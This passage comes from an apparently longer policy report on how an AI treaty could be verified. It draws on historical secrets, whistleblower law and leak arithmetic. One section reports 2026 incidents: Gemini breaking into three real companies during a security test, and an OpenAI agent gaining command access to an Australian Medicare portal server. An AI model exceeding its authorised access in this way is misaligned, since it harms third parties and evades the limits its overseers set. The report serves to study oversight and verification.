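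Journalists and insiders helped most by showing where to look or explaining what a measurement meant. Exiles drew attention to Natanz, and foam makers told reporters why they were using a banned gas. Openness helped in both cases, but much of it was outside the state under suspicion. Newspapers and campaign groups abroad published what the exiles and foam makers knew, so they didn't need a free press in their own country. The scientists who traced the gas also worked mainly in open societies, where they could accuse a powerful government's industry without asking permission.

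The INF Treaty remains the clearest case in which verification gave both parties enough confidence to keep disarming. It covered large objects made in known factories, and the Soviet leadership wanted the agreement to work. Verification has a much weaker record with smaller or more easily hidden activities. In North Korea, inspectors could date a speck of plutonium to within about a year but could not tell whether the country had enough for a bomb.

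## What came to light in open societies, and what stayed secret

How much a verifier should worry about countries without a free press and protected whistleblowers depends partly on how much these expose in open societies, and how quickly. Open societies have kept weapons research secret for years and nuclear experiments for decades. But they have also exposed secrets while the officials responsible were still in office, whereas the full story of the Soviet and Syrian programmes came out only after those governments fell.

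### American research on germ weapons

Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed three secret American projects in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, published in The New York Times on 4 September 2001. In one, which began in 1997, the CIA tried to buy a small Soviet bomb to learn how well it could spread germs. When that failed, the CIA had a contractor test a model without a fuse. Pentagon specialists also built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts anyone could buy. Both projects used harmless substitutes for germs. The Pentagon was also planning to engineer a more dangerous strain of anthrax, which Russian scientists had described in 1997, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

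The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research but doesn't define it. Government lawyers decided that the model bomb was defensive, but a State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even part of a bomb. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the research "foolish, but not illegal". According to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001), a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency disagreed with the official reading of the treaty. It is still arguable whether the secret research the newspaper exposed violated the convention.

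Much of the government had not known about the projects either. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon never reported the Nevada factory to the White House and that nobody briefed President Clinton on the projects. The CIA said it had briefed the appropriate committees of Congress on its own work. If so, some legislators knew about the bomb before the public did. Secret briefings may help a legislature restrain its own government, but they give foreign verifiers no information.

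Secrecy may also have kept the convention from getting inspectors. The draft protocol that the United States rejected that summer would have required governments to disclose where they did certain kinds of defensive research and to open those sites to visits. Administration officials said the need to keep the projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. A Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, denied any connection and said the protocol would have made defensive research very hard. Other officials feared that the protocol would show adversaries where the country was most vulnerable. The transparency-security trade-off arose here in a country with one of the freest presses in the world.

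Exposure had little effect abroad. European governments that had supported the protocol said nothing in public, though one European official told Brugger that the US government would have been the first to complain if another country had done such work. Leonard thought that arguable violations rarely become big issues unless some government takes them up for other reasons. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article and drew governments' attention to other matters.

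Members of the convention exchange declarations about their biological activities, but *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes low participation, doubts about whether the declarations are complete, and restricted access to many of them. In this case, about four years after the first project began, reporters supplied information that the treaty gave its members no reliable way to obtain.

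### Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons

Mordechai Vanunu started work as a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1976. The Israeli government had never confirmed that it had nuclear weapons, but in 1986 Vanunu gave a British newspaper, The Sunday Times, details and photographs of what went on inside Dimona. Analysts concluded that Israel had between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association (2004).

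Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome before the article appeared. A Jerusalem court tried him behind closed doors, convicted him of treason and espionage, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that observers considered this lenient, since each count carried a maximum sentence of life. He spent more than 11 years in solitary confinement, which Amnesty International considered cruel, inhuman or degrading. After his release in April 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country.

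Israel held free elections and had independent newspapers, but military censors restricted what the newspapers could print about nuclear weapons. A country can therefore be open about most subjects but not the one a verifier cares about. Vanunu was abroad when he spoke, so he was strictly speaking a defector, even though he came from a democracy. Like the Iranian exiles who revealed Natanz publicly, he relied on a free press in another country.

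Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret programme Vanunu exposed did not violate it, and the IAEA had no general right to look for nuclear weapons there. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, his disclosure brought Israel little international pressure. It does show how much one insider with a camera can add to satellite pictures of a building's roof. His case also shows the risks that colleagues could face if they did the same.

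### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections in 1975. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling the IAEA. Most of this work came to light through dust samples, inspectors' questions and a new duty to report, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), and no newspaper had uncovered it.

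The plutonium experiment was the oldest secret that samples revealed. In the spring of 1982, when South Korea was a military dictatorship, scientists in Seoul dissolved a small assembly of uranium that they had irradiated in a research reactor and tried to extract the plutonium. At the end of May, the government reported that the assembly was still in the reactor. It later reported discarding the assembly as unirradiated material.

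In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles containing traces of plutonium in samples from the South Korean laboratory. The agency was cautious because the technique was fairly new in such laboratories. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the following March the government admitted the experiment, 22 years after it took place. By then South Korea had been a democracy for more than 15 years. A similar technique had contradicted North Korea's declaration within months.

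The laser experiments are a better test of openness, because they took place in 2000, when South Korea had free elections and a free press. About 14 scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used lasers to enrich uranium. They produced only 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. Inspectors asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and the government refused both times. They visited in March 2004, after South Korea's Additional Protocol had come into force, but could not take samples.

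The protocol also required South Korea to declare more of its nuclear research. When the government submitted its first declaration on 23 August 2004, it disclosed the laser work and said it had learned of the experiments only in June. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the research institute thought it could conceal them because the amount of uranium was small. Perhaps the scientists' employers were willing to stay silent but not to sign a false declaration that inspectors would soon check.

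Inspectors found that even this declaration left out some of South Korea's work turning uranium compounds into metal. The government said it had made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s, but it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994, so the agency could not confirm the total. After the agency asked about something it had noticed in open sources, South Korea disclosed in October that it had also tested a chemical method of enrichment between 1979 and 1981.

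The agency's governing board considered South Korea's failure to report a serious concern but noted that the quantities were not significant, according to its chairman's conclusion (IAEA, 2004). The irradiated assembly contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than one ten-thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as significant. South Korean reporters can't fairly be blamed for missing this, and their failure is little evidence of whether they would have missed a bomb programme. The case is more relevant to violations that need only a room and a few specialists, as a banned experiment on an algorithm might.

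South Korea's government was slow to admit what inspectors had found, even though the country is an open society. But once it admitted the experiments, it let inspectors interview the scientists, take samples and seal the equipment, and it took neither a war nor a change of government to get that access.

### A newspaper that waited

In 2002 President George W. Bush signed an order that let the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, monitor the international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court's approval. Risen and Lichtblau (2005) revealed this in The New York Times. Nearly a dozen current and former officials had spoken to them because they were concerned about the programme's legality and oversight. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it had delayed publication for a year after the White House warned that the story could help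 terrorists.

The New York Times held its surveillance story for slightly longer than that. Two journalists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story*, that editors had considered publishing it before the November 2004 presidential election. In August 2006 Bill Keller, the editor of The New York Times, acknowledged that he had decided on the eve of that election to hold the story, according to Salon's *What the Times knew, and when it knew it* (2006).

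People in other institutions that are supposed to make a society open also knew about the programme. The administration had briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees in Congress, one of whom wrote to the vice president about his concerns. The judge in charge of the court that approves such surveillance complained to the Justice Department, and her complaint helped persuade the administration to suspend parts of the programme in 2004 and tighten the rules. Neither the judge nor the legislators told the public, so anyone watching from abroad would have seen no sign of this.

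The surveillance programme broke no arms control treaty, but a government could make the same appeal to editors about a secret AI project. Competition between publishers may limit how long such an appeal works. One of the two journalists said the newspaper published the story once it realised that a forthcoming book by Risen would reveal the programme anyway, and called this an important consideration. Keller denied that the book had determined the timing.

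Editors may also have become less deferential to the government. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave a large collection of its documents to journalists working with The Guardian and The Washington Post. Dean Baquet, who became editor of The New York Times the next year, told WGBH (2014) that he was now far more sceptical of government requests not to publish. One editor's statement is weak evidence of how newspapers would behave in a crisis, but losing a story that big to competitors gives them a reason to hesitate before agreeing to delay publication again.

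### AI incidents in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers found that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Although the incidents were unintended and did not violate a treaty, they are useful tests of how long it takes for something embarrassing at an AI company in an open society to become public, and who discloses it.

In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test run by the contractor Irregular. The model's task was to retrieve information from an invented company, but a real company had the same name, and Irregular had accidentally left the model connected to the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it identified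 the systems as real.

Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It argued that they didn't warrant disclosure because they caused no harm, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Jack Cable, the head of another security company, objected that the models were carrying out real cyberattacks. Google said it had informed the three companies and the federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It did not name the companies or the version of Gemini. These first reports mentioned no official inquiry into the incidents.

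The press mattered a great deal here because Google had decided against publishing. But the press could act only after someone else had noticed what happened. The contractor detected the break-ins and, about two months after the tests, notified Google.

The Australian case is unusually well documented. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the server behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

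The government's systems did not detect the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. The company attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

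Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about two weeks after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that the government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law and consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence, though officials privately thought that unlikely. Ministers also planned an AI safety law with stricter duties to report incidents, and hoped to pass it in early 2027.

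Parliament then added details that neither the company nor the government had volunteered. A minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The messages showed that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the staff were ready to. Openness let outsiders reconstruct the government's response almost hour by hour, though it contributed little to detecting the incident.

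Both developers had an interest in finding out why their systems had misbehaved, and they could admit the incidents without admitting any intent to harm. A company deliberately breaking a treaty would have no such interest. It might not keep logs that would expose it, and it would certainly not send them to a foreign government.

### What silence from Chinese developers would mean

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in tests by Irregular before Google did. All four companies are American. If Chinese developers had published no comparable reports, that would be poor evidence that their systems were better behaved or their tests more carefully isolated, though either could be true.

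The American incidents all involved the same fault in one contractor's tests, so a developer that never used that contractor might have avoided them by luck. Another developer might have had similar incidents without noticing, since OpenAI found the Australian one only by going back through its records. A Chinese company might also have told its own government and nobody else. Google also told the American authorities before it told the public, but a newspaper was then free to ask about it and print the answer. The Chinese government controls what newspapers there can publish, so the answer to a similar enquiry might not be printed.

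Silence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often such incidents become public, and nobody knows that for either country.

When a company in an open society has reported no incidents, it may be that they haven't come to light yet. In August 2026, Google appeared to be one of the few leading developers without such an incident, although Irregular had already told it about three. A comparison that month with a Chinese company that had reported nothing would have wrongly treated Google as having no incidents.

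### How long the secrets lasted

| Hidden activity | Time until public disclosure | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| American model of a germ bomb | About 4 years | Officials who spoke to reporters |
| South Korean plutonium experiment | 22 years | Inspectors' samples |
| South Korean laser enrichment | About 4 years | A new reporting duty |
| American surveillance without warrants | At least 3 years | Officials who spoke to reporters |
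| Gemini's break-ins | About 4 months | A newspaper's questions |
| OpenAI agent's breach in Australia | About 3 months | The developer's email to the government |

The table omits Israel's nuclear weapons because the government has never said when it built the first one. The state secrets in the table lasted about as long as many of those in closed states, where secrets lasted 4 to 17 years. Judging by these figures alone, openness seems to make little difference.

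The comparison is unfair to open societies because they were hiding much smaller things. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people, whereas South Korea's laser experiments involved about 14. None of the open societies here hid a programme on the Soviet scale in breach of a treaty. Openness may deter such programmes or expose them before they grow. But the cases cannot prove that openness is the reason, because a large secret that nobody has yet uncovered would also be missing from this record.

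The AI incidents became public much faster, after three or four months, but that may still be slow for an AI treaty. A large data centre could pass the proposed training limit in little more than a day. News that arrives three months later could justify penalties and deter the next violation, but it could not stop the training run.

### Where open societies keep inspectors out

Open societies can also make formal inspection harder. Officials must respect property rights, companies can demand protection for trade secrets, and legislators can attach conditions to a treaty before approving it. A closed state may be less willing to admit inspectors, but once its leaders agree, few factory managers can refuse them.

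The US Congress wrote several such limits into the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The convention forbids a state to refuse a challenge inspection, but the U.S. Code allows the president to deny any inspection that he or she decides may threaten national security. A refusal could therefore be legal in the United States and still break the convention.

Another section of the U.S. Code bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States and lets a site's owner or operator decide who takes the samples. These rules may protect a company's secret formula. But laboratories abroad exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992. If North Korea had enforced a similar rule, outsiders would have had to trust measurements made inside North Korea.

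Property rights add another step, because an owner can refuse to let inspectors in, and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. Most judges might grant one, but the company would gain time to move or delete something. The law confirms that the convention does not reduce anyone's constitutional rights, and it has rules on keeping companies' information confidential. Under *22 USC 6744*, the government may still disclose information when it decides that this is in the national interest. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it can also keep journalists from seeing what inspectors have learned.

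Congress was similarly cautious about the IAEA. The U.S. Code sets conditions on the agency's environmental sampling at particular places, including an assurance to congressional committees that the sampling will not expose anything of direct national security significance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the country has more such secrets to protect than most states the agency inspects.

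These limits are at least public, so other governments can read them before signing an agreement and ask for something in return. They can't do that when a closed state invents an excuse as inspectors arrive. But other governments can also copy the limits. If American law let the president refuse any inspection of a data centre, China could reasonably demand the same exception for its own leaders. If AI inspectors needed to take records of a training run to a laboratory abroad, a rule like the one on chemical samples would stop them in either country.

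## Whether insiders report violations, and how a treaty could reach them

Other people at Dimona probably knew much of what Mordechai Vanunu knew, but only he took photographs to a newspaper. A treaty can rely on insiders only if enough of them are willing to report a violation and have someone safe to tell. Evidence on how willing they are is limited, and most of it concerns corporate fraud in open societies, where a whistleblower usually risks a career rather than a long prison sentence or a relative's safety.

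### How often people report wrongdoing

The simplest method is to ask people, as William Evan did in an international opinion poll on disarmament and "inspection by the people", included in Melman's 1958 volume. Such a poll can show whether the public accepts the idea of reporting secret weapons work, but it is a poor guide to what a missile engineer would do. The respondents risked nothing by answering, and probably few were in a position to discover a violation. Western pollsters also couldn't freely ask Soviet citizens, whose answers would have mattered most to an American verifier.

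Records of what people actually did are better evidence. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the finance scholars Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with about 17 per cent of the detections, auditors with 10 per cent and the financial regulator with 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

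Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where American law often lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. But health care may differ in other ways, since an outsider would struggle to notice a false medical bill.

None of these percentages measures how willing employees are to report fraud, because nobody counted those who knew about a fraud and stayed silent. The sample also leaves out frauds that remained hidden. In a later paper, the same three scholars estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors who had a strong incentive to look closely. Most corporate fraud may therefore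 escape notice even in a country with a free press, independent courts and rewards for informants.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Baker and colleagues put the awards for 2023 alone at $600 million, which implies that the tips contributed to at least $2 billion in penalties. Rewards can evidently attract valuable reports, though some informants might have come forward without them. An AI treaty would need another source of money, because catching a hidden training run doesn't automatically produce a fine that could fund the reward.

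In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws focused on illegal activity when many of the practices that worried them were still legal. A treaty could solve the second problem by making those practices illegal. But the signatories chose themselves, so the letter can't show what share of their colleagues would report a violation.

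### The arithmetic of leaks

A secret that many people share can come out even if each of them is very unlikely to talk. Suppose that *N* insiders each have the same chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one leak in *t* years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

For 500 insiders over three years, *Nt* is 1,500, and the result depends almost entirely on *p*.

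In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) made the best-known attempt to estimate *p*. He wanted to know whether thousands of people could have hidden a faked moon landing, and he based his estimate on three real American secrets. The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which he estimated at most 30,000 people had kept secret for six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which up to 6,700 health officials kept quiet for 25 years while doctors withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. The third was unreliable forensic work at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), involving about 500 people over six years.

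Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the smallest *p* that would make this true. PRISM gave the lowest figure, 4.09 in a million per person per year. The FBI case gave the highest, 2.45 in 10,000, about 60 times as large. The table applies both figures, and an invented rate of 1 in 1,000, to secrets lasting three years.

| People who know | 4.09 in a million | 2.45 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
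|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 31% | 78% |
| 150 | 0.2% | 10% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.5% | 6% |

Three years of silence from 500 people would be almost no evidence of compliance at the lowest rate and fairly good evidence at the highest. For an even chance that one of the 500 leaks over those three years, *p* would have to be about 1 in 2,200. At Grimes's lowest rate, an even chance of a leak would require more than 56,000 people.

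Grimes's own formula gives 69 per cent instead of 78 for 500 people at 1 in 1,000. He treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks, so that average can never exceed one. His formula would give a secret known to everyone on Earth a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. The difference disappears when *p* is very small.

The larger problem is the data. The Skepchick blog post *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* criticises Grimes for relying on three cases, guessing how many people were involved and leaving out conspiracies nobody has exposed. That omission makes the estimate of *p* too high, because the sample contains only groups in which somebody eventually talked.

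But Grimes's headcounts lower his estimate of *p*. He counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, although he thought that far fewer people knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, *p* would be 100 times higher, and the chance of a leak from 500 people in three years would rise from 0.6 to about 46 per cent. Grimes concedes that studying exposed secrets may bias his estimate upwards, but he expects his generous headcounts to outweigh this. Nobody can check this without a list of the secrets that never came out, which doesn't exist.

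All three secrets also come from one open society, and a rough comparison with the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the American rates may not apply elsewhere. If 30,000 people had understood that programme, even Grimes's lowest rate would imply about an 82 per cent chance of a leak in the 14 years before a senior insider defected. Probably far fewer people understood it, or Soviet insiders were less likely to talk than that rate implies.

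People also differ in how willing they are to speak, and governments can exploit this. If 495 of 500 insiders would never report anything and the other five each have a 1 in 10 chance of doing so every year, the average is still 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a leak within three years is still about 79 per cent. But if the government identifies those five and moves them to other work, the chance of a leak falls to zero while the headcount barely changes.

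A willing insider also needs someone who will listen. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed the FBI's forensic failings, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the problems became public. Grimes counts those years as secrecy. If an outside body had been ready to receive Whitehurst's first letter, the secret might have lasted months. *p* therefore depends partly on the channels available to insiders, which a treaty could improve.

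### How many people would know

Developers' contributor lists give some idea of *N*, though only for older projects that nobody had reason to hide. Besides the lists for GPT-4 and Gemini, Baker and colleagues counted 529 names for Meta's Llama 3, of whom Meta classed 222 as core contributors. Scher and colleagues found 470 names for GPT-5. For three Chinese models, they found 199 (DeepSeek-V3), 177 (Qwen3) and 168 (Kimi K2). If everyone on DeepSeek's list had known about a violation and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it each year, the violation would have had a 45 per cent chance of being reported within three years.

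A project that wanted secrecy could probably use fewer people. David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people in the world with a very large computing budget to develop a leading model. But these lists omit most of the builders, suppliers and office staff who might notice an undeclared data centre.

Automation may reduce the number further. Scher reports that leading AI companies are trying to automate their own researchers' work, and he expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement comes into force. Once AI research no longer needs humans, he argues, a secret project will need only computing power. It might not need much. He cites a finding that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100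 chips.

Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI replaces every engineer, a project would still have leaders, builders, maintenance staff and perhaps human overseers. They also suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to report violations and refuse to help with them. A violator could remove this training or never include it, but whoever did so would know about the violation and might report it themselves.

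That protection would be weak if a government needed only one or two trusted specialists. In the bottom row of the table, even if each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret each year, a group of 20 would have a 94 per cent chance of keeping it for three years. Whistleblowers may therefore be most useful in the early years of a treaty, or for violations that need a large new building.

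### What the law protects now

Current whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to their own country's authorities. A treaty verifier would need these laws to protect people who report to a foreign or international body, including those who report on their own government.

| Law or proposal | What it offers | Main gap for an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Protection for people who report breaches of the Act | Purely military and national security systems fall outside it |
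| California's SB 53 | Protection for safety staff at the largest AI developers | Does not provide for reports to foreign inspectors |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal protection for AI workers | No right to pass classified information to a foreign verifier |
| Chinese reward schemes | Money for reports to Chinese authorities | Officials may treat a report sent abroad as a crime |

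Scher and colleagues note that the AI Act extends the European Union's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules forbid retaliation, and an employer that punishes someone who has made a report generally has to prove that it had another reason. The rules also protect some disclosures to the press. But a European government running a forbidden military project could argue that neither the AI Act nor its whistleblower protections applied.

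California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is 100 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A small laboratory could therefore break the treaty they propose without being covered by SB 53, though its staff might have some protection under California's general employment law.

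Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect AI workers who report violations of federal law or serious dangers to public safety, and stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. It would not by itself authorise anyone to tell a foreign inspector about classified work. An American official who did that could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, even if the information revealed a treaty violation.

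China also pays informants. Since 2021, its market regulators have offered up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000, for reports of serious violations such as unsafe food or medicines, and encouraged company insiders to come forward. In 2022 the Ministry of State Security set rewards of 100,000 yuan or more for the most valuable reports of threats to national security. A closed state can evidently run a reward scheme when its government wants the information and decides who receives it.

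Unless China changed its laws when it joined a treaty, an engineer who told a foreign verifier about a hidden Chinese data centre could go to prison, even though reporting it to Beijing could bring a reward. In 2023 China broadened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data relating to national security and interests, and in 2024 it revised its State Secrets Law. Officials have wide discretion over what these terms include.

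### Interviewing Iraq's scientists

The Security Council tried to overcome this problem in Iraq. Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave inspectors broad legal powers to conduct interviews. They could interview any Iraqi without government observers, at a place of their choosing, and could take people and their families out of the country to talk.

Few people in Iraq agreed to speak to UN inspectors alone. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that his team had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews. All of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or speaking at the office of the government's monitoring agency. By 7 March, the inspectors had asked 38 people, and 10 had agreed to their terms. Seven of those ten interviews took place in the final week, as an invasion approached. The late increase suggests that the government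 had much more influence over whether scientists agreed than their own preferences did.

Blix had been uneasy from the start about interviewing witnesses abroad, and said that his inspectors would not abduct anyone or serve as a defection agency. But he did not think private interviews inside Iraq were enough, because inspectors could not easily ensure that nobody had pressured a witness beforehand. He told the Council that he planned to request interviews abroad shortly, but the inspectors left on 18 March without having held any.

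A scientist who accepted an invitation abroad would have identified himself to Saddam Hussein's security services before saying anything. Taking his wife and children with him might have protected them, but not his parents, brothers or cousins. Colin Powell told the Council in February that Iraq had threatened scientists and their families and made the scientists sign statements that disclosure carried the death penalty. Other claims in that speech proved false, so his account alone is not good evidence. But scientists had reason to fear Saddam's government even without such threats.

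Iraq's scientists were largely right that the banned weapons were gone, but fear made even their honest answers nearly worthless as evidence, because inspectors had no reliable way to tell an honest denial from a coached one. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has banned weapons, and suppose a scientist in a state without them would always deny having any. If a frightened scientist in a state with weapons would also deny it 95 per cent of the time, one denial should lower the verifier's estimate only to about 49 per cent. If that scientist felt safe enough to admit the truth 40 per cent of the time, a denial should lower the estimate to about 38 per cent.

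Some proposals for AI would recreate part of this problem. Article IX of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted provides for interviews with AI researchers and lets the researcher's home state oversee them. This oversight would help stop interviewers from threatening people or asking for trade secrets, but in a closed state it would also put an official in the room with the witness, as most Iraqi scientists had requested. An observer from a neutral country could watch for misconduct with less risk to the researcher.

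### Routine visits to a verifier's building

Baker and colleagues propose mandatory visits so that no employee has to risk asking for a private conversation. The inspected state would regularly send relevant employees to a building near their workplace that the verifier had physically secured. Compliant workers would go as often as anyone else, and every visit would last the same time, so attendance alone would reveal nothing. The scheme assumes that ordinary encrypted messages are not safe enough, because a government could put a camera behind an employee or tamper with the employee's computer.

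Employees may know that something is wrong without realising that it is a violation. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest showing them the parts of the state's declaration that concern their own work. The state would load the material onto a computer, and representatives of both sides would supervise its use without seeing the screen. The verifier would also take a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that the employee had seen the same declaration the state had made elsewhere. An engineer who had spent six months on a model could then notice that the state had declared only two months of work on it.

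The state might send actors or leave important people off the list. Verifiers could look for missing names in scientific papers and on social media, check whether visitors understood the work they claimed to do, and compare the team's size with that of similar teams elsewhere. The actors could also reveal the deception. Some groups of specialists are small enough for a verifier to contact most of their members. A hardware security researcher told Baker and colleagues that the United States had perhaps 100 to 200 people in that field, including graduate students. A violator might need some of these researchers to defeat monitoring equipment.

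The visits would take little staff time at a single AI developer. If 500 employees each came for half an hour every three months, that would total 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's working time. For a chipmaker with 100,000 employees, the same schedule would take 200,000 hours. At companies that large, Baker and colleagues would limit the visits mainly to the most relevant staff and leave others to use anonymous internet channels.

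The great advantage of routine visits, compared with Iraq, is that a witness doesn't have to volunteer. But the visits conceal a witness's identity only until the verifier acts on the information. Suppose one of 500 visitors reports an unlisted building and inspectors arrive there the next day. If only six of the visitors knew about the building, the government has six suspects. Verifiers could wait, or include the building in a series of apparently random inspections, but a delay would give the violator time to finish a training run or move the chips.

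Baker and colleagues also want the two sides to agree on permitted questions, so that the state could find out from its employees if the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. This is a reasonable safeguard against spying, but it also gives the state a reason to question people after each visit. A government could ask every employee to repeat the conversation and look for inconsistencies. The treaty could forbid such questioning, but the verifier would depend on a frightened employee to report any that took place at the next visit.

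Verifiers would have some ways to tell whether the system worked. Any organisation with hundreds of employees makes mistakes in its records, so honest staff should occasionally point out a small error. If nobody did so during the visits, the verifier could suspect that managers had told staff what to say. The two sides could also agree to insert a few false entries and see how many employees reported them, much as Szilard wanted citizens to hunt for planted bombs. As with his scheme, a government could undermine the test by letting employees report only harmless errors.

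### Protection and asylum clauses

Witnesses who report violations need protection, which existing arms control treaties rarely provide. Scher and colleagues point out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards would protect an informant whose own government retaliated. Article X of their draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of them.

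The article would require governments to prevent dismissals, threats, prosecutions, travel bans and violence against these people. Confidentiality agreements would not apply to protected reports. The treaty's technical body would maintain anonymous reporting channels, and member countries would offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Mistreating an informant or revealing a protected identity without authority would violate the treaty.

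Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for the asylum clause. A 1949 law let the Central Intelligence Agency bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. These laws allowed people to enter the United States but could not make a hostile government let them leave, which is the harder part of an asylum promise.

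Two other parts of the draft weaken the protection it offers. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, and states that the body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. The same article protects informants' identities, but it doesn't specify which rule takes precedence. Under a literal reading, a Chinese engineer's report about China would go to the Chinese government, and its details could identify the engineer even without a name. The draft could correct this by allowing the body to withhold a report from the country it concerns.

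The second difficulty is that a challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious and might lead the other country to act on its own intelligence. But an insider could risk prison to report a building, and the government could still keep inspectors out.

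Protection clauses are also weakest against the most serious violators. A government already hiding a forbidden data centre has little more to lose if it is also found to have mistreated a witness. The clauses would deter a company or local authority much better if the national government wanted to comply, as China's apparently did once the illegal use of CFC-11 became known.

### False reports

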